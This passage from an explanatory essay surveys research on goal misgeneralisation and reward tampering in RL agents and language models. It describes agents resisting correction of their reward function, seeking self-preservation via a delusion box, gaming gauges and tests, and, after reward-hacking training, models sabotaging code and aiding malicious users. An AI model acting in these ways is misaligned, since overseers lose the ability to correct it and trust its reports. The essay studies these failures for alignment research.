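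Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found the same behaviour. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had probably been hitting it by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also sought the coin correctly when it kept learning in the test levels without any reward information.

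Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function separately from its policy. The value function gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through. The value function was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it every time. The policy seemed to have learned "move right", while the value function had learned something like "be next to the wall". A single network trained on one reward can therefore contain more than one proxy.

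In another of the paper's games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

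With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent can open only three chests, so it should collect every key it can reach. If there are instead 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are worthless and collecting them wastes time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of one method for choosing training levels, uses these numbers to separate levels that mostly hide the difference between the goals of collecting keys and opening chests from levels that mostly expose it. Keys are also a more frequent sign of progress than chest openings, which Langosco and colleagues suggest may have made keys easier to learn from.

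### Trees that stop growing back

An agent doesn't have to wait for somebody to change its surroundings, because its own success can change them. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a 10 × 10 grid with ten trees and gave it a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. No proxy entered the reward function. When fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

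where n is the number of trees left, n_max = 10, r_max = 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29. With one tree it is about 0.09, and with none it is one in a million. An agent that keeps the grid nearly full can therefore chop about three times as many trees in the long run as one that leaves only a single tree standing, and an agent that chops the last tree may wait a very long time for another.

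The agent learned continuously, without resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid stayed nearly full and every improvement in chopping brought more reward. This experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once the agent became skilled, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid running in parallel. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to chop only when at least seven trees remained. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not learn this.

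One could also call this ordinary incomplete learning, since the agent had never seen a sparse grid and corrected itself after enough experience of one. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation because they treat everything the agent has experienced as its training data. Either way, the example shows that an agent can correct itself too late even when its reward has measured the right thing throughout.

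A second experiment shows the effect of limited experience more clearly. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In test episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training in episodes of 100 steps was enough to remove the difference.

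In a third case, the agent could observe its own reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training it could follow a guide that did. When the experimenters substituted a guide that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and its score became more and more negative. An agent whose goal was its observed reward would have stopped. This one had acquired the goal of following the guide, presumably because the guide had made checking the reward unnecessary during training.

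### Coloured shapes and earlier training

These experiments show that a proxy can become the goal, but they don't predict which one will. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, including for agents that learn one task after another.

Brown and Young's agents were image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters. Each agent moved through 8 × 8 mazes, a new one every episode, and received +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Each object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained copies of these 12 further, each on one of the eight red or black objects, producing 96 more. Their main analysis uses these 108 agents. Another 190 agents, trained on mazes that could also contain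 an unrewarded distractor, bring the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Adding a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent met every pair in 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any. For most pairs, training had never rewarded one object over the other, so the agents could have chosen inconsistently.

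To check for consistency, they gave each object a single score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 100 points more than B, the agent should choose A 64% of the time. If B also scores 100 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 76% of the time. No set of scores would fit circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all 298 agents. So the agents mostly chose as if each had a stable ranking of the objects.

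Shape tended to matter more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Both results could hold if some shapes are harder for a network to pick out than others, but they cast doubt on a general rule such as "networks prefer shape".

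Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red highly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did.

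### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young built a small model, called latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences without looking inside the agent. It simulates training on a few hidden variables instead of the network's millions of weights.

Each object becomes a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with 1 for the features it has and 0 for the others. The model gives it the value

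v = φ · Sw

The ten numbers in w are the hidden variables that change during training. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If only one object is present, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With two objects, the probability of reaching each one is proportional to its e^v, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

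To simulate a stage of training, the model raises the objective

J = p + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

by moving w uphill in 100 small steps. The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards uncertainty and keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The steps stop changing anything when v reaches 1/τ, so if there is no distractor and the stage runs to completion, the result is

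w ← w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The next stage starts from the w that the last one produced. The numerator is the gap between the target and the object's current value, much like the error in the temporal-difference update. If earlier training has already closed most of the gap, the new stage changes little.

A simplified case shows how this produces the observed effects. It assumes that training on one feature doesn't affect the others, that all values start at 0, and that the target is 1. Crosses have a learning strength of 9, and red and diamonds have 4 each, close to the fitted strengths. Each training stage closes the gap to the target and divides the gain between the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths.

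| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

In the third row, the red diamond is worth 1 after the first stage. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, which leaves only 0.5 to be divided. Crosses end at 0.35, compared with 0.69 for an agent that trained only on the red cross. The agent in the third row would favour a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest training was on a cross. Brown and Young point out that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning predicts a similar effect called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food from one cue learns little about a second cue added to it.

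An outer loop adjusts 57 numbers (the values in S, τ and the starting value of w) until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible across all agents and pairs. The average divergence between predicted and observed choices was 0.151 for the fitted model, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. That fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and compared only the two objects.

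A more convincing result is that a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two, with an error of 0.185. A version that used only the last stage did much worse (0.264). A version that used both stages but ignored their order came fairly close (0.202), and on the full data it was almost as good as the complete model. So what an agent has trained on matters a great deal, but the order matters less than the red-cross example might suggest.

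Brown and Young describe this as a toy setting. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each training sequence had at most two stages and was run once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The best possible scores under that assumption had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object could have its own score. They hope to apply the approach to large AI systems that go through several stages of training. That would first require identifying the relevant features, which is easy for coloured shapes but much harder for goals such as honesty or helpfulness.

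### A goal or a bundle of reactions

An agent can have a consistent ranking of objects without representing a goal. A network that moved towards whatever part of the image looked most like a cross would pass the Elo test too. Shah and colleagues accept this, since their definition requires only that the behaviour fits a goal and that the agent could carry out the intended task. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through plans or outputs using an internally represented objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because somebody designed it to keep water in a bottle and it does no searching itself.

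Langosco and colleagues tried to tell from behaviour alone whether a policy pursues a goal. They compared how well a path through a grid fits a mixture of agents, each aiming at one square, with how well it fits a mixture of fixed policies with no goal. A path that went competently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while the path of a policy that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. But the test needs a list of possible goals in advance, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

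An agent's behaviour can be misleading about what it has learned, as a policy that people can read shows. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small task in which an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal square. The learned policy was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests on what the agent sees, and it solved the task consistently. The agent followed the wall by keeping an empty space on its left and avoided stepping into lava, but nothing in the tree referred to the goal square. Training on randomised layouts produced a policy that could solve those layouts too.

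The reactions in a neural network are much harder to read, but researchers can look for a part of it that tracks the goal and then change that part. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind on a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese near the top right of a maze. The paper reports that some of the network's channels, which are grids of activity laid out like the maze, track where the cheese is. When the experimenters replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse in most cases went to the top right instead, where the cheese had been in training. This suggests that the network had both a representation of the cheese's position and a separate pull towards the old location, which could override that representation.

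It is harder than it first appears to say which goal a trained network has. If the network represents its goal, some part of it should track the goal's location as the goal moves, and changing only that part should send the agent competently to the new place by whatever route is open. This should work even from starting points and around obstacles that the agent never met in training. The cheese channels meet the first condition but only partly meet the second. A bundle of reactions has no such part, so changing one reaction alters the agent's behaviour in some situations but not in others.

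### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without being given a world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

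Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict how the agent would next enter each square and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the board description it receives as input, and together their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes came closer to what it later did, so the network was apparently using the time to improve its plan.

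Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans in levels they had built with a short and a long route. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. In the network's last layer, this made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker because it came from examples in which the network replaced a route that ran into difficulty.

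In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found a mechanism that could explain those examples. Certain channels hold the future path of a box or the agent, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. At a wall or other obstacle, the activity becomes negative, and the negative activity spreads back along the path and erases it, which leaves room for an alternative.

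Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. Memorised responses to familiar boards would be unlikely to improve in this way. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, but they found similar path channels and connections in four other trained networks.

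Several channels in this network mainly mark where the targets are, and the planning process works backwards from those squares. This is good evidence that the network represents places to push boxes to, but it doesn't show what makes a square a target for the network. The process begins with connections that respond to how a target looks, and in training a box earned reward on every square that looked that way. If the designers kept the appearance but moved the reward elsewhere, a network that had stopped learning would presumably still plan a route to the squares that look like targets. Both studies altered the network's plans, but neither separated a target's appearance from its reward.

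Planning therefore helps an agent reach its goal but does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a better model of the world can make matters worse, because an agent with a biased estimate of reward will pursue the wrong goal more competently. If a cabinet blocked the usual way to the green lamp on the dead dock, a robot with a few fixed reactions might stop in the hall with some charge left. A robot that planned a route to the lamp would go around the cabinet and drain its battery at the dock.

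## Pursuing the resource or pursuing its measurement

A robot that plans can drain its battery even if no lamp is involved and its reward comes from an accurate battery gauge. This can happen if the robot has a way to change the gauge's reading without charging the battery.

### Two ways to score a plan

Suppose a planning robot has a gauge that shows its charge on a scale from 0 to 100. Technicians press a button beside the gauge after fitting a new battery. The button sets the gauge to 100 and holds it there for the rest of the day, whatever the battery's charge. The robot's world model is accurate, so it predicts that pressing the button will change the gauge but won't charge the battery.

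One version of the robot chooses the plan with the highest expected gauge readings:

a* = arg max over a of E[g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T | h, a]

The other version chooses the plan with the highest expected charge:

a* = arg max over a of E[U(s₁) + U(s₂) + … + U(s_T) | h, a], where U(s) is the charge in the battery in state s

Here a is a plan, h is everything the robot has observed and done so far, g is a predicted gauge reading and s is a predicted state of the world. Both versions predict with the same world model. In the table, the battery starts at 20, each robot plans three steps ahead, and standing still uses almost no power.

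| Plan | Charge at each step | Gauge at each step | Score by readings | Score by charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | 15, 60, 100 | 15, 60, 100 | 175 | 175 |
| Press the button and stay | 20, 20, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Press the button, then drive to the dock | 20, 15, 60 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 95 |

The two robots behave identically unless someone leaves the button within reach. In that case, the robot that scores readings presses the button and then has no preference between docking and standing still, while the robot that scores charge goes to the dock.

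The second robot still relies on its gauge, because it has no other way to find out how full its battery is. Unlike the first robot, it treats a reading as evidence about the charge, and it predicts that a reading produced by the button will be bad evidence. That prediction depends on its world model. If it had learned only that the charge always equals the reading, it would predict a full battery after pressing the button, and would press the button as readily as the first robot.

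*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses the same distinction to define misalignment. A reinforcement learner's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards it receives, while its designer has preferences over sequences of world states. Misalignment is the expected difference between the two on a common scale, given what the agent actually does. By this measure, a robot that scores readings is well aligned as long as its actions leave the gauge accurate. Its misalignment rises when it presses the button, even though its objective has not changed.

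### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described the problem in general terms in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings, through which all the agent's observations pass. The box initially leaves the observations unchanged, but as part of each action the agent can give it a program that alters them.

Their agents are modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate and plans perfectly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent averages r̄ when it leaves the box alone. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is then worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, since rewards might be perfect if there is no box. The agent will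 therefore use the box by the time that

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box once P exceeds 0.67, and one that averages 0.9 will use it once P exceeds 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume the agent explores until it is sure enough of the box for the argument to hold.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the goal is defined by observations. Suppose an agent succeeds when it sees a certain sequence, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can display the sequence in two steps and reaching it without the box takes five, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻³, or one in eight. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations correctly will have the box show it something predictable. Of the four kinds of agent in the paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It learns most from observations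 it can't predict, and it can't learn much about its surroundings from a display it has programmed itself.

The reward learner has to falsify only its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations to use the box. This advantage matters when Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that the agent has nothing to lose and let the environment alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reward learner with a delusion box then has exactly the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program.

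The robot with the button gives a rough idea of why. If the gauge goes blank when the battery is flat, a robot that plans far enough ahead will press the button and then charge to keep the gauge lit. Its battery would be full and its designer might notice nothing wrong, but it would have no reason to deliver parcels unless the deliveries kept it running.

Ring and Orseau give arguments for these results and prove them only where they can. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Both arguments concern agents that plan explicitly for their inputs, and assume that the agent has found out how to control those inputs.

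### Utility over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed avoiding the delusion box by having the agent calculate utility from its world model. He illustrates the idea with his dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of them. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because it would change what he sees but not what he believes about his own dogs.

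The calculation has two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, giving simpler models a higher prior probability. It then averages utility over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Hibbard works through an example with three switches, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is on if exactly one of r and v was on, except that 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with anything it chooses.

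An agent that keeps watching can always guess correctly, because r is what s was one step earlier. If it turns on the false display, it has to extrapolate from the last thing it saw, and the random changes accumulate. After about 70 steps its guesses would be right 72% of the time, and eventually they would be no better than a coin toss. The display has no effect on r, so it cannot raise the agent's utility, and the agent leaves its view clear.

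In this example, the proposal depends on the agent having learned that the display affects only its observations, and on its having a continuing need for information, which comes from the 1% of random changes. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to look, so it would neither gain nor lose by deluding itself. He describes his results as a demonstration by examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

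*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will also have far simpler failures than self-delusion. Its example is somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Judging future plans by the present reward function

The button changes the input to the robot's reward function. A capable robot might also change the function itself, for example by editing the code that converts a reading into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. It credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early solution to the second, which he needed for agents that could rewrite any part of their own program.

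Let Θₜ stand for the reward function installed at time t, and let R(S; Θ) be the reward it assigns to state S. At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

so it can raise its total by installing a more generous function. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(S_m; Θₖ)

An agent that pursues the resource itself judges every future state by its current utility function. Switching to a function that assigns higher values would not make any state better according to the current one, and would usually lead the agent to neglect what it currently values.

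An agent that foresees that a new reward function will change its later behaviour has a reason to resist the change, even when it is a correction. Everitt and colleagues show this in a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer intends each diamond to be worth +1 and each rock −1, but the installed function has the signs reversed by mistake. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can change the signs itself by standing on certain squares. The scores below are for a version with one rock and one diamond.

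| Agent | Effect on the reward function | Brings to the goal | Reward it observes | Reward the designer intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will observe | Sets both signs to + | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Uses its present function and plans for later changes in itself | Avoids the user to keep the function as it is | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes in itself | Lets the user correct it | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

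The agent in the third row plans as if it will always keep its current reward function. It has no reason to seek a correction or to avoid one, so it walks past the user on its way to the goal and afterwards pursues diamonds. The agent in the second row may be preferable if accidental damage to the reward function is more dangerous than an uncorrected mistake.

Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind these results. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own later versions. The agent in the second row needs a further assumption, that reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise it might alter its function just to learn something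 from the user's reaction.

This design also doesn't keep the robot from pressing the button. If the robot's present reward function takes the gauge reading as input, that function gives a high score to any future in which the gauge shows 100. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the design with Hibbard's, so that the present function scores what the agent believes about the world. They also observe that an agent has less incentive to falsify an input it needs for other purposes. A robot that covered its camera with a picture of a green lamp would have trouble finding the doorway. The gauge lacks this protection because the robot can still steer with a false reading.

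### The near and distant readings of reward

So far the designer has chosen whether the robot plans for readings or for charge, but an agent may have to work out what its reward depends on. In the robot's experience, the battery's charge, the gauge reading and the reward have always risen together. The robot can explain its rewards by a distant cause (the charge) or a near one (the reading), and both explanations make the same predictions until the reading stops matching the charge.

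Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can rule out the near explanation. Suppose the designer notices the trick with the button, removes the gauge, and starts checking the battery by hand and typing in the reward. The robot now has evidence that the gauge was not what mattered, but it could still be the number reaching its learning program that matters, because every reward it has received, from the gauge or the designer, arrived as such a number. A better sensor only moves the near cause somewhere else. Similarly, each of the gut's sensors responds to something closer to energy than taste does, but that is still a proxy for energy.

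An agent that takes both explanations seriously has a reason to test them. Suppose the robot gives the near explanation a probability of 10%, receives an average reward of 50 per step and has 1,000 steps left. Pressing the button once might lose it one step's reward of 50. If the near explanation is right, the robot gains 50 on every remaining step, for a total of 50,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000, a hundred times the possible loss.

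This calculation depends on several things that need not hold. The agent has to plan for reward over a long period, it has to think of the near explanation and find it reasonably plausible, and testing it has to be cheap. If the robot expected the designer to switch it off after the test, or gave the near explanation a probability of one in 10,000, it would leave the button alone. The claim that no observation can refute the near explanation seems to me stronger than the claim that the agent will act on it, 

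because only the second depends on the agent's prior beliefs and its options.

A designer can try to build the distant explanation into the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that treat everything the user tells them as evidence about an intended reward function that they never observe. Such an agent can't tamper with its objective, and it has a reason to keep the evidence informative. But the designer has to supply the rule for how the evidence relates to the intended function, because the agent sees only the evidence and can't learn the rule from experience. A mistake in the rule could lead the agent to dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

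The stakes depend on how capable the agent is. In an article in The Decoder about the 2022 paper, its writers say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The reasoning is similar to that in Ring and Orseau's survival result. An agent that controls its own reward can still lose that control, and people might take it away.

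### What a policy gradient strengthens

All these arguments concern agents that predict rewards and choose the plan with the most. Many trained networks don't work this way. In policy-gradient training, a common method for large networks, reward enters only through the update to the weights:

θ ← θ + αR ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the list of weights, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. A positive reward R moves the weights in that direction, and a larger reward moves them further. The network does not need to receive R as an input or represent it anywhere.

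An objection from 2022 starts from the fact that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot has docked a thousand times because it recognised the dock and steered towards it, training has strengthened those two behaviours. It has strengthened an interest in reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce the docking. On this view, a robot that has learned to care about docking and later discovers the button will evaluate the button by what it already cares about. Pressing it would bring no docking, and the resulting update might make the robot care less about docking in future, which is a further reason not to press it.

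One reply is that training selects networks for high reward, so it should tend to produce networks that seek reward. Those who raise the objection answer that the same reasoning would predict that animals pursue fitness as such, because natural selection favoured it, but few do. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, which is how goal misgeneralisation arises.

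The objection is stated only for model-free training, in which the network learns how to act without learning an explicit model to plan with. It does not extend to AIXI, which would maximise reward. Systems that search through future moves and score them by predicted reward are at least partly like AIXI. How far the objection applies to them may depend on how much of their skill comes from the search and how much from a network that has already learned which moves are good.

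Exploration is a second limit. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing the button on any trip. Over 1,000 trips, it has about a 10% chance of pressing it at least once. Over 100,000 trips, it is almost certain to, unless learning has made the press less likely. Once it has pressed the button and received a high reward, the update makes another press more likely, whatever the robot cared about before. Some learning algorithms seek out unfamiliar situations, which helps them solve tasks with rare rewards, and they would probably find the button much sooner. So part of the disagreement is about whether the agent finds the button before or after it acquires goals that would lead it to leave the button alone.

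Shah and colleagues' agent could see its own reward and still followed a guide when doing so lost it points, so making reward visible is not enough to make it the goal. But that agent never needed to consult its reward during training. An agent that had to check its score to succeed might have learned to pursue the score.

### Evidence from language models

The objection applies less clearly to language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from a great deal of text, some of it about rewards, tests and grading. They can therefore have thoughts about how a task is scored from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

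MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that fails the designer's objective, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. They gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in other settings, where it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and attempted sabotage while working on software.

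A simple desire for reward doesn't explain this well, since helping a malicious user earned the model nothing. In another version of the training, the experimenters told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Similar rewards for similar actions led to different behaviour elsewhere, apparently depending on what the model took its actions to mean. This fits the view that reward strengthens whatever produced an action better than the view that reward becomes the goal. The result also supports the reply about exploration, because a model that already knows about a trick doesn't have to discover it by chance. But the experimenters supplied that knowledge, so the results don't show how often a model would develop this way by itself.

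In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Mallen and Shlegeris place the rival views in one framework. They expect training to favour any motivation that leads to behaviour that training then reinforces. This could be a desire for reward itself, a desire for later influence that the system pursues by earning reward now, or a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three can earn high reward in training, so predicting which will emerge requires other considerations, such as which motivations are simplest for training to produce.

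In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a test had been mainly concerned with how the test's scorer worked. An agent that wanted a high score would behave this way, but so would one whose training had strengthened a habit of finding out how tasks are graded. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make the agent choose between scoring well and finding out how the task is graded.

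This evidence makes it hard to argue that trained systems will never be concerned with how they are scored. It gives weaker support to the prediction that they will pursue reward above everything else, which comes mostly from the theory of ideal planners.

### Finding the resource inside the model

Suppose a designer avoids all these problems and builds a robot that scores predicted states of the world by the charge in its battery. The designer still has to specify which part of the robot's world model represents that charge. This is easy for a chess program because the programmer writes the model and knows what each part represents. But when a robot learns its own model, the parts aren't labelled, so somebody has to find what represents charge.

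Hibbard proposes describing the target in advance and having the agent look for a match in the model it learns. In his example with the switches, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because exactly one variable fits. The description would be ambiguous if there were two hidden variables, and the agent would have nothing to pursue if there were none. For the physical world, he suggests descriptions made up of text, images and recordings, which might pick out a particular person and that person's health. He acknowledges that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match later.

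Matching the wrong variable may be worse than finding no match. Suppose the designer searches the robot's model for the variable that best predicts past gauge readings. If the gauge is usually off by a point or two, a variable for the true charge will differ from the readings by that amount, but a variable for the gauge will match them exactly. The search will therefore select the gauge variable, and the robot will go back to pressing the button, even though its utility function is formally defined over states of the world.

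A match can also stop being correct. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one of two states with (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief with (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed.

Some resources can't be picked out, however good the model is. For example, the robot might have a reserve cell that no instrument measures and that affects nothing the robot can observe. The cell fills at only one of two docks. A robot that valued charge in this cell could visit both docks for years without learning which one filled it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when reward depends on states an agent can't perceive, the problem is in general impossible to learn, even under assumptions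 that rule out irreversible mistakes. A utility function over states lets an agent care about more than its readings, but the agent can pursue only states that its readings carry information about.

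## How much is lost when proxy and resource come apart

An agent that maximises a proxy may lose anywhere from none to all of the resource's value, depending on how wrong the proxy is and where it is wrong.

### An upper limit on the loss

Let r be the reward a designer would give with a perfect measure of the resource, and let r̂ ("r-hat") be the proxy. J_r(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect, measured by r. The policy π* is the best one for r, and π̂ is the best one for r̂. The loss from maximising the proxy is J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂). Adding and subtracting the proxy scores of both policies leaves it unchanged:

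J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = [J_r(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy score than π̂. Dropping it gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ [J_r(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the proxy undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the policy the agent ends up with.

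Suppose a robot estimates from its camera image how much charge it will get in each of three places. One of them, the storeroom, has no socket but has a green exit sign. Each trip ends at one place, so a policy's score is the figure for that place.

| Place | Share of training visits | Charge r | Estimate r̂ | Error r̂ − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North dock | 70% | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hall socket | 29% | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
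| Storeroom | 1% | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |

The robot goes to the storeroom and gets no charge. It loses 1.0, because the north dock would have given it a full charge. The limit on the loss is (1.0 − 0.9) + (1.2 − 0) = 1.3. The average error size on the training visits is only 0.11, and the storeroom contributes barely a tenth of that. If the estimate for the storeroom were 0.8, it would still be the least accurate in the table, but the robot would go to the north dock and lose nothing.

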